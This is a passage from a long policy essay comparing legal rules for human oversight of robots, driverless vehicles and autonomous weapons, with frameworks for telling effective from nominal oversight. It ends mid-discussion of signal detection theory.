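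A manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling identical units without complying until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot first sold in July 2028 could thus stay on the market for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission may also narrow Article 14 for particular products if another Section A law already protects people equally well, and it has until August 2027 to specify those cases.

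### Factory robots

The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, will be the main law for factory and warehouse robots. Under the omnibus, the Commission must add safety requirements for high-risk AI to this regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a guide from the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, says that as a result manufacturers will, in principle, not need separate assessments for the AI component and the whole machine.

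Under the omnibus, the new machinery rules must ensure that the AI Act's relevant requirements "are reflected". The listed requirements include Article 14 and the duties on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, but not Article 26. The robot's manufacturer will have to make oversight possible, but these rules will not require the factory owner to give the overseer enough training, authority and support. General workplace safety law still applies to the owner, though it was not written with the overseer's job in mind.

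The Machinery Regulation requires that, where an autonomous mobile machine needs supervision, a remote supervisor receive a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and position. The supervisor must also be alerted to dangerous situations that require intervention, and may only stop the machine, restart it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

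In one respect this is stricter than Article 14, because the work stops if the supervision link is lost. But the machine can only send alerts about dangers it recognises. A delivery robot, for example, would probably count as mobile machinery. If it were about to hit a man stepping backwards out of a doorway, a supervisor watching forty other robots would need an alert, but the robot could not send one if its software had failed to recognise him.

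### Driverless vehicles in the EU and the United Nations

EU vehicle law has a weaker link to Article 14. The European Commission's *Article 109* requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts new technical rules for automated vehicles. This gives the Commission more discretion than it has over machinery rules, which must reflect those requirements, and it does not change vehicle rules already in force. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles allow a "remote intervention operator" to help from outside the vehicle (remote assistance) but not to drive it (remote driving).

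The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulations for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report, describes two votes on identical requirements, first under a 1958 agreement and then under a 1998 one. Members of the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement has no such mutual recognition, but its members include the United States, Canada and China. The version under the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

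Reports disagree about when the new global rules for driverless vehicles take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected them to take effect in about a month, but the secretary of the UN working party told AFP they would do so in January 2027. The later date is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, because the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object. By December 2026, the regulation had been adopted but was probably not yet in force.

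The UN rules for autonomous vehicles require the manufacturer to have audited procedures for managing safety throughout the system's life, and to test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads. The manufacturer must also monitor the vehicles after sale and equip them to record safety data. Finally, it must present a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules don't set a single score that every vehicle has to reach.

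The rules require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. As with the Santa Monica crash, the result of that comparison can depend on whether it includes how the system approaches a hazard or only how it brakes.

The rules also cover vehicles with no "fallback user", a person who must take over when the system asks, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. None of the main requirements the UN has publicised limits how many vehicles a remote worker may handle or how quickly that worker must answer. A company that depends on remote staff for safety would presumably have to defend the arrangement in its safety case. The rules do not yet cover pavement robots. The UN's expert groups concluded only that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need their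 own category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. Under section 1, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that is safe only while somebody watches the road therefore cannot qualify as self-driving. The government must also write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

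Some authorised cars will still have a "user-in-charge", a person who is not driving but sits where she could take control. While the system drives, section 47 protects her from prosecution for offences arising from how the car is driven, such as speeding or running a red light. The protection can end if the car signals her to take over and she does not do so in the time allowed. She remains responsible for things she can still control, such as insurance and children's seat belts.

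Responsibility for how the car drives passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer. The company does not face the same criminal liability as a driver, but a regulator can fine it, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation, and withholding or falsifying safety information can be a crime. Someone injured by the car would usually claim from its insurer, which must pay under a 2018 law and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

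A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems on journeys with no user-in-charge. A robotaxi company in London will therefore need an oversight arrangement, even if nobody is watching each car, ready to brake. The government plans to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027, so most of it does not apply yet.

The Act treats the user-in-charge much as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend, because it reduces her responsibility along with her ability to act. Whether anyone who understood the risk is then held responsible depends on how well the regulator investigates companies.

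### California and the US Congress

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, took effect for driverless cars on 1 July 2026. Police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice to the manufacturer, since there is no driver to fine. The car must have a two-way voice link so that emergency workers beside it can speak to a remote human, and the manufacturer must keep an emergency telephone line open.

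The same law lets emergency officials send a company an electronic message marking an area, such as the streets around a fire. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. In 2026, the state's motor vehicle department adopted rules that give companies 30 seconds to answer calls from first responders. The rules also set training and qualification requirements for remote staff.

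Few civil rules on oversight set time limits like these, and the limits cover events slow enough for a person to help. A car blocking a fire engine can do harm for several minutes, so an answer in 30 seconds may be useful, but it would not have helped the child in Santa Monica. A company could also send an order to its fleet within the limit while a stalled car stayed where it was.

Federal proposals differ over what to regulate. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking first responders, driving through crime scenes or backing up intersections. The proposal followed incidents in San Francisco in which Waymo cars stalled, ran out of battery and needed towing (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). Better software for remote workers would not have removed the need for a tow truck. A House bill, the SELF DRIVE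 Act of 2026, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, much as the UN rules do. In the Senate, Ed Markey's Stay in Your Lane Act would require companies to define their vehicles' operating limits and keep the vehicles within them.

### China

China regulates autonomous vehicles through operating permissions and national standards. Its transport ministry issued trial guidelines in December 2023 for commercial passenger and freight services. A fully autonomous taxi may run without anyone aboard in an approved area if the city government agrees and a remote safety officer is assigned. The guidelines set an unusually clear staffing limit of three cars per officer. Officers must know how to take over a vehicle in an emergency, whereas the EU's 2022 rules forbid staff from taking over a vehicle remotely.

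China is preparing a mandatory national standard for automated vehicles. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported in June that the standard would add detailed requirements for Level 4 cars and for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. It would also strengthen user training and information to discourage misuse. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese state portal China.org.cn, reported that the drafting was complete and the standard was going through approval. It was therefore not yet binding.

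Rules for humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, a standards committee under China's industry ministry published a framework of the standards the country intends to write for humanoids and embodied AI, from components and complete machines to safety and ethics. The framework guides the people who will write those standards, but does not oblige a factory to put a trained person in charge of a humanoid or give that person a working stop control.

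### The regimes compared

| Regime and timing | Who must oversee | Powers required | Response time | How a company shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses from December 2027, products from August 2028 | People chosen by the deployer | Understand, disregard, override, stop in a safe state | None stated | Technical documents and a conformity assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation: from January 2027, with AI additions by August 2028 | A supervisor, where an autonomous mobile machine needs one | See the machine's state, stop or restart it, move it to safety | None stated | Conformity assessment, by an outside body for some machines |
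| UN Regulation No. 185: expected January 2027 | No constant human monitor required | Depends on the vehicle's design and any fallback user | No general limit for remote staff | Safety case, tests, audits and monitoring after sale |
| Britain's 2024 Act: planned for late 2027 | A licensed operator, if there is no user-in-charge | Detect problems and respond | Set in authorisations and regulations | Authorisation, licensing and continuing duties to report |
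| California: from July 2026 | Remote staff of the vehicle company | Speak to emergency crews, redirect the fleet | 30 seconds to answer a call, two minutes to redirect | Permits, records and police notices |
| China's taxi guidelines: since December 2023 | A remote safety officer for at most three cars | Take over in an emergency | None stated | Local approval |

### Do the laws ask for something people can do?

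Critics of mandatory oversight object that lawmakers have given people a role without evidence that they can perform it. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to notice anomalies, resist automation bias and intervene, but a manufacturer does not have to show that they catch a certain share of faults, or catch them soon enough to prevent injury. If people turn out to be bad at the job, the law may make them take the blame for accidents without improving safety much.

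This objection applies most strongly to the clause on automation bias, because being aware of a bias does not remove it. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, also find that the Act divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider must enable overseers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how long their shifts are, how many alarms they handle and whether they get into trouble for stopping the machine. The omnibus weakened a related duty. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the amended text they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

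Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to address, in particular, the risks that remain after other safeguards, so it doesn't assume that a watching human can make a dangerous machine safe. The Act separately requires risk management, testing, accuracy, robustness and records. Baum and Laux add that the legal duty goes beyond placing a person where she could intervene, because she must be prepared and able to do so effectively. If she can't, a manufacturer that has only fitted a stop button has not complied.

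This reply holds if the layers are separate. They are not if a manufacturer accepts a weaker detector because a supervisor is watching, and the supervisor relaxes because the detector has been approved. A regulator could check for this by asking whether the machine would still be acceptable if the supervisor never intervened. Britain's definition of autonomous travel comes close to applying that test to cars. The surgical robot might fail the test and still be worth using if surgeons reliably catch its errors, but its safety would then depend on their ability to do so, which the manufacturer should have to demonstrate.

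California's rules are easier to enforce because they require less. An inspector can call the emergency line and time how long it takes someone to answer. Testing whether a surgeon would notice a robot making a wrong cut and stop it in time would require an experiment with surgeons, which Article 14 does not expressly mandate.

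## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

The EU's AI Act excludes purely military systems, and no treaty yet deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. States have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike soldiers and civilians alike. It has separate protocols for particular weapons, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. According to the news agency AP, 128 countries have ratified the convention, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Any agreed text is therefore limited to what the most reluctant state will accept, which may be much less than most states want.

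From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch spent 30 days in formal meetings drafting "a set of elements of an instrument". In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial machine transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, he said the group's mandate was to draft these elements without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The elements could therefore become part of a treaty or a political declaration, or not be used at all.

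A simple case helps test what the diplomats wrote. A soldier is flying a small explosive drone towards enemy lines by radio when jamming cuts the link, so nobody can call it off. The drone continues under the control of its software, finds a vehicle and dives into it.

### Three positions

Campaigners want a treaty that bans any weapon outside meaningful human control and regulates the others. In November 2026, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, issued with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for one year of negotiations on a protocol. Much of their case is that armies will be far less willing to give up autonomous weapons once they have bought them, trained with them and built plans around them. Waiting for clear evidence of harm could therefore leave it too late for a ban.

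In a position paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which has a special role in promoting the laws of war, explains that an autonomous weapon strikes when something in its surroundings matches a general target profile. The user therefore can't determine in advance who or what it will hit, or exactly when or where. For this reason, the ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects are too unpredictable and those that target people, and restricting the rest. Diplomats call this combination the two-tier approach, and the UN Secretary-General has also asked for a binding treaty along these lines.

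The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains why it would treat people differently from objects. The law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using a weapon that targets people would not carry a serious risk of breaking the law. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. Among objects, it would allow only "military objectives by nature" as targets, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it is carrying troops, but it may look the same an hour later when it is carrying shoppers. A tank does not switch between military and civilian use in this way, but civilians may be standing next to it, so the ICRC also wants limits on where and for how long the weapon operates.

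Russia, the United States and some others think existing law is enough or oppose new binding rules. International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever technology they use. Israel argued during the September talks that the text should specify the lawful outcome but not the decision process that leads to it. Roff's example of the unguided mortar supports this view, because insisting on a human role could lead to civilian deaths. Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional limits and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

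This position is hardest to defend when the outcome depends on a judgement that nobody could make. The law requires people to weigh expected civilian harm, and a commander who doesn't know which vehicle a drone will select, or what will be parked beside it, has little basis for doing so. If each state also decides for itself how much human control is enough, other states can't easily tell whether that state has any control over its weapons.

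### The American standard

The US military has its own rule, Directive 3000.09, which the defence department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Weapons with autonomous functions must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review many of them before development and again before the military fields them. Some types, including certain defensive systems, are exempt from this review.

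The word "appropriate" lets the required judgement vary with the weapon and the setting, and the judgement needn't come at the moment of firing. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control". The directive's wording suits a military that uses everything from torpedoes to missile defences, but outsiders can't use it to show that a given level of judgement was too low.

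The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to ensure that, if communications failed, the weapon would attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Under that rule, the soldier's drone could finish an attack on a vehicle he had picked but could not look for another. The rule did not cover weapons that had passed review as fully autonomous, since those are meant to choose their own targets.

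### The draft of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, was provisional, on the understanding that nothing was agreed until everything was. It characterises an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, for example by instructing a drone to look for armoured vehicles.

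The draft prohibits using such a weapon if its effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the Chair had asked states whether people must always have direct control while a weapon selects and engages its target, or whether they could sometimes exercise control beforehand. The draft lists measures that states "should" take, but doesn't answer this question outright.

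One measure in the draft is to operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations. A commander could not treat the software's classification of a target as the legal assessment. But the draft doesn't specify how soon before the strike the commander must make that assessment.

Another measure is to ensure that the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These resemble the operating limits on a robotaxi, but they include no numbers. The ICRC, which supports the measure, acknowledges that it sets no maximum area or time. Two armies could both claim to have set limits even if one allowed its drones ten minutes over a single field and the other allowed ten hours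 over a province.

The limit on engagements partly meets Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks. A drone that destroys itself on impact can attack only once, but a reusable drone with six small bombs could attack six times on one order. A limit of one engagement would make it wait for a new order after the first attack.

The draft would also have states ensure that the system can't significantly change its mission parameters, including by learning while it operates, without human intervention. This would prevent a drone from reclassifying trucks as armoured vehicles on its own. The word "significantly" allows smaller changes, such as a new route around bad weather, but could lead to disputes about which changes are small. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted to keep an assurance that only a human could change the target and mission parameters.

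The measure on deactivation matters most when the link to a weapon fails. Under the draft, states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "or", a drone that nobody can reach can still comply if a timer disarms it after 15 minutes. The timer would prevent the drone from lying armed in a field for weeks, but it wouldn't prevent a mistaken attack before the timer runs out.

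Finally, states should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects". The ICRC cites this measure as restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The July 2026 draft no longer contained that restriction, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored.

### "Control and human judgement"

At the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the Chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine transcript, shows that diplomats spent hours on the word order because "human" describes both judgement and control in the old phrase but may describe only judgement in the new one.

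Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must control the weapon continuously. It argued that people can exercise judgement when they design the weapon, plan the mission and decide to activate it. Britain added that armed forces rely on many kinds of control, that human mechanisms are only one of them, and that human judgement must remain. Pakistan replied that people take all of those measures, since they draw the boundary, set the time limit and choose the target profile. It said that leaving out "human" would suggest that a machine could control itself.

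States had a more practical disagreement over the Chair's proposal for the next sentence, which allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly" provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Norway objected that this seemed to make a decision before the weapon was activated sufficient in every case. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires constant care to spare civilians, so an attacker may have to reassess when circumstances change. Norway, Ireland and others wanted people to remain able to act on their judgements while the weapon operates.

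Singapore answered that nobody could do this for an air defence system with seconds to respond. Norway said its wording meant that if the law requires a judgement at a certain time, a person must be able to apply it to the weapon then. The wording did not demand constant direct control. Pakistan usefully distinguished between planning an attack carefully and being able to stop it. A commander may plan with care and still have no way to stop the attack when a school bus arrives.

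The ICRC took a middle position. It agreed that humanitarian law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Someone who fires an artillery shell can't steer it, but she knows where it will land and roughly what is there at the time. The longer a drone searches and the wider the area it covers, the less its user knows about where it will strike and what will be there.

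### What the final report left out

The group adopted its report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report contained a requirement for control and human judgement, an explanation of how people exercise them, and measures on risk and accountability. States had never before agreed on so much text about autonomous weapons in this process, and Russia, the United States and China were among those that accepted it.

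They did so after substantial cuts to the text. Under one deleted paragraph, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, with a narrow exception for training and countermeasures. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, the Chair removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil and several others regretted the deletion. Without this paragraph, the elements restrict what an army may do with such a weapon more clearly than what a company may build and sell.

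Human Rights Watch found that the final version also dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States". Austria complained more generally that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The loss of the predictability and reliability requirements may be the most damaging. A ban on weapons whose effects can't be anticipated needs a way to tell which weapons those are, and the ICRC had said in August that these requirements helped put the ban into practice. As In den Bosch pointed out, the report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. But that is a looser test than reliability, because an engineer may understand that an unreliable drone mistakes one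 tractor in ten for a tank.

The text's legal scope also narrowed. Human Rights Watch says it went from all international law to humanitarian law alone. In den Bosch's summary instead refers to "international law applicable in armed conflict", and Norway had argued that similar wording would still include human rights law wherever it applies in war. Under either description, the report barely covers police use of autonomous weapons in peacetime.

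Before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated its own understanding of the text, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. It said that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the paragraph on changes to the mission does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within parameters a human has already authorised. Turkey's statement does not bind other states. But even Norway had accepted that control need not be constant or direct, so the remaining dispute is about when a person must be able to intervene.

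### Would the agreed words forbid the drone?

Suppose first that the soldier had marked one particular tank before the link failed, and the drone only followed it, so the drone did not select the target. On 4 September the Chair recorded that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people behind the attack have determined, such as a particular formation, and not a category from which the weapon chooses. This suggests that an attack on a marked tank falls outside the new rules, although the Chair also stressed that a system's capability matters more than its purpose. If the drone could also select targets on its own, lawyers could dispute whether the rules apply. Either way, the rules probably don't forbid the strike, provided that the soldier had good reason to expect it to remain lawful for the remaining seconds of flight.

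If the soldier had instead authorised the drone to attack any armoured vehicle within a certain square kilometre over the next fifteen minutes, the drone would select the target, so it would be an autonomous weapon under the agreed characterisation. The strike would probably be allowed in open country that civilians have left, because the soldier could anticipate its effects fairly well. It probably would not be allowed in a town with buses and delivery vans on the roads, but existing law already forbids attacks whose effects the attacker can't limit. The lost link itself doesn't affect the answer in either place.

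Norway's reading could change this, because under it the law requires a new judgement if the soldier learns after nine minutes that a convoy of refugees has entered the square. By then he can no longer act on one. An army that took Norway's view would have to keep such drones away from places where civilians could plausibly arrive, or make them abort when the link fails, whereas Israel's view would let it rely on the limits it set beforehand.

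The drone's behaviour is most troubling if it was sent only to observe and starts hunting for targets when the link fails. If the software made that change by itself, it would have significantly altered its mission without human intervention, contrary to the December draft. But an engineer could have programmed the switch from observing to attacking months earlier. On Turkey's understanding, the drone would then be acting within authorised parameters, as long as a commander had approved the setting. The same attack could therefore be a forbidden change of mission or an authorised one, depending on a setting that the soldier may never have seen. A better test would be whether somebody had approved an attack in that place and period, knowing that the link might fail.

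Unlike the agreed elements, the ICRC's proposal would ban software that selects people as targets, however small the search area, so the drone could not legally attack a man with a rifle. The ICRC would still allow the fifteen-minute search for tanks if the user could limit the effects. Campaigners who demand human control over each attack would probably reject that search, because no person chose the vehicle.

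Military planners have a serious objection to any rule that makes a drone abort when it loses its link to its operator. An enemy with a jammer could defeat every drone that complied, so an army that followed the rule would lose to one that ignored it. Letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen answers much of this objection, because jamming in the last few seconds would no longer save the target. The objection is a weaker reason to allow an open-ended search, because the software would have to replace the soldier's judgement as well as the radio link.

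### Two more years

The convention's Review Conference began meeting in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Seventy of them were parties to the convention, about 55 per cent of all parties and far from a consensus. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed such negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that Russia and the United States opposed a binding agreement and that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate".

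On 21 November the parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The expert group will develop the text and recommend what its legal nature should be, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

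The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now produce an instrument rather than a list of elements for one. But Russia or the United States can still prevent that instrument from becoming binding, and a state that wants delay has gained two years to develop and sell weapons. As of December 2026, the agreed wording creates no new legal duty for the soldier or his army.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Without the consensus rule, they could include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. The major military powers might not join, and Russia has already called discussion in other forums counterproductive. If those powers stayed out, the treaty wouldn't bind the armies most likely to have the weapons, though it might still make them harder to sell and more embarrassing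 to use.

### Votes and promises outside the convention

No state can veto a UN General Assembly resolution, so the Assembly's votes better show what most governments want. In 2023 its disarmament committee approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russia and India voted against, and China, Israel and Turkey abstained. That resolution mainly stressed the problem's urgency and asked for a report. In 2025, 156 states backed a text that, according to Stop Killer Robots, asked the convention's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Support has stayed roughly level as the requests have become more demanding, but the resolutions are not binding.

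In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the most explicit promise on human control of weapons between the United States and China. A year later, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 118 votes in favour and 9 against, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France among the opponents. Their opposition doesn't show that they want machines to launch missiles, because a government may accept a principle and still refuse to let other states define it. Neither the promise nor the resolution covers the soldier's drone, which carries an ordinary explosive.

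In the United States, a private company has also tried to set a limit. In February 2026 the defence department insisted on being able to use AI models supplied by Anthropic for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the models of the time were not reliable enough for such weapons, but did not rule them out for ever. The department argued that the law and its own policies should govern how it fights, not a supplier's terms of service. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

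The department's point about who should make military policy was reasonable, because voters can't remove a company's executives and the department can turn to a less cautious supplier. But "any lawful purpose" excludes only what the law prohibits. Until states agree on binding rules, it could include using a drone that searches an empty square kilometre for armoured vehicles and attacks one that no person has seen.

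## How can effective oversight be told from nominal oversight?

A treaty, safety law or company policy can put a person in charge of a machine without giving that person any real influence over it. Oversight is effective if it measurably lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. It is nominal if someone holds the role but lacks the information, time, power or attention to change the outcome. An organisation chart, or an inspection that only checks who the overseer is, is not enough to distinguish the two.

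In a hypothetical warehouse, mobile robots carry heavy shelves along aisles that people also use. When a robot plans to enter an occupied aisle, a supervisor sees the planned movement on her screen and can press a button to stop the robot. What evidence would show that her oversight protects people in the aisles?

### Four conditions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns et al., 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and sets out four conditions, all of which a person must meet to do so.

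The overseer needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the machine or its effects. The warehouse supervisor has none if her button is broken, or if its signal reaches the robot after the shelf has hit someone. Sterz and colleagues call such a control a "pseudo-option". An employer can also take this power away even if the button works. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had the authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

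She also needs what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognize an imminent risk and know which action would avert it. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but if the cameras miss a blind corner, or nobody has told her that the robots often fail to detect a crouching person, she will let dangerous movements through without realizing they are dangerous.

Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. An exhausted supervisor may lack it, and so may a healthy one whose job is too uneventful for anyone to stay focused. Self-control doesn't require slow deliberation. Sterz and colleagues count it as a real decision when someone slams a stop button by reflex, milliseconds before a factory robot injures a worker.

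Finally, she needs fitting intentions: she must want to reduce the risk and give other people's interests proper weight. Employers shape these intentions. A supervisor who earns a bonus for every shelf delivered may see a danger, have a working button and still wait. EDPS reports experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias and others from one that was not. The professionals did not tend to prefer the fair recommendations, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

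If a supervisor clearly fails any one of the four conditions, that is enough to show that the oversight is nominal, but it is harder to use the conditions to show that oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, since that varies with the setting, and a supervisor who appears to meet all four conditions may still miss half the dangerous movements.

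### Judging oversight by its results

In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last.

Handover is the least demanding form of oversight. A person takes over when the machine fails or reaches the limit of what it can do. If a robot stops at a fallen box and signals for help, the supervisor has to understand the scene and guide the robot safely. Handover depends on the robot detecting that it is in difficulty, and the EDPS warns that automated systems often can't do this.

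Error detection is harder because the machine keeps operating as normal. If a robot misclassifies a kneeling worker as a stack of boxes, the supervisor has to notice without an alert. She can prevent harm only if the error leaves a visible sign, she recognises it, and an available intervention works.

The most demanding aim is synergy, where the person and machine together do better than either would alone. To achieve this, the supervisor must stop the machine's bad movements without interrupting its good ones. A needless emergency stop can topple a loaded shelf, so a nervous supervisor may create new dangers.

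Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. The supervisor works in the real-time layer, where she can halt a single movement. In the systemic layer, an engineer might study a month of near misses, find that most happened at one corner, and lower the robots' speed there. In the compliance layer, a safety officer checks whether the operation meets its legal and contractual duties and can order changes. A company can therefore have good systemic oversight even if nobody can react fast enough to stop a particular robot. In that case, it should not count the person at the screen as a safeguard against collisions.

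Adding people doesn't automatically add protection. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, documenting who did what showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The researchers used these cases to describe oversight and did not measure whether the framework reduces harm.

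### When an approval protects less than a monitor

Making a machine wait for permission, as many people would instinctively do, may not make oversight effective. Suppose a warehouse adopts this rule and its robots request 10,000 approvals in a 40-hour week. A supervisor working without breaks would have about 14 seconds for each request, and almost every request would be harmless. She would probably soon approve them by habit.

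Baum and Laux argue that a required approval of this kind can provide less oversight than a person monitoring a process that can run without them. They compare two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", which lawyers widely read as requiring a person in the decision chain. A perfunctory click may satisfy that wording, but not Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective oversight. To meet that standard, the warehouse might let routine movements proceed without approval and have the supervisor concentrate on the few that pass close to people.

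Requiring a supervisor's approval still guards against the supervisor being absent, but a bored supervisor may approve actions without checking them. Baum and Laux base their argument on concepts rather than experiments, so a company would have to find out whether absence or boredom is the greater danger in its own warehouse.

Their analysis also makes it harder to judge a supervisor by what she does. When no intervention is needed, a supervisor who watches carefully leaves the same record as one who is asleep, although only the careful one would have stopped a dangerous movement.

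### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for an AI system's errors. For the warehouse supervisor, stopping a dangerous movement is a hit, allowing one is a miss, and stopping a safe movement is a false alarm.

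How often each occurs depends on the supervisor's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell dangerous movements from safe ones, and her threshold, which is how much evidence of danger she needs before she presses the button. Better cameras or training may raise her sensitivity, while a manager who complains about delays is more likely to raise her threshold.

Suppose that 10 of the week's 10,000 proposed movements are dangerous. The supervisor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 2% of the 9,990 safe ones. She therefore makes 9 correct stops and about 200 wrong ones, so only about 4% of her stops are correct. The warehouse staff see that nearly all her stops are mistaken, and they press her to stop fewer robots.

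If she gives in, the standard model allows a rough estimate of the cost. It assumes that the evidence of danger follows a bell curve for safe movements and an identical curve, shifted upwards, for dangerous ones. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

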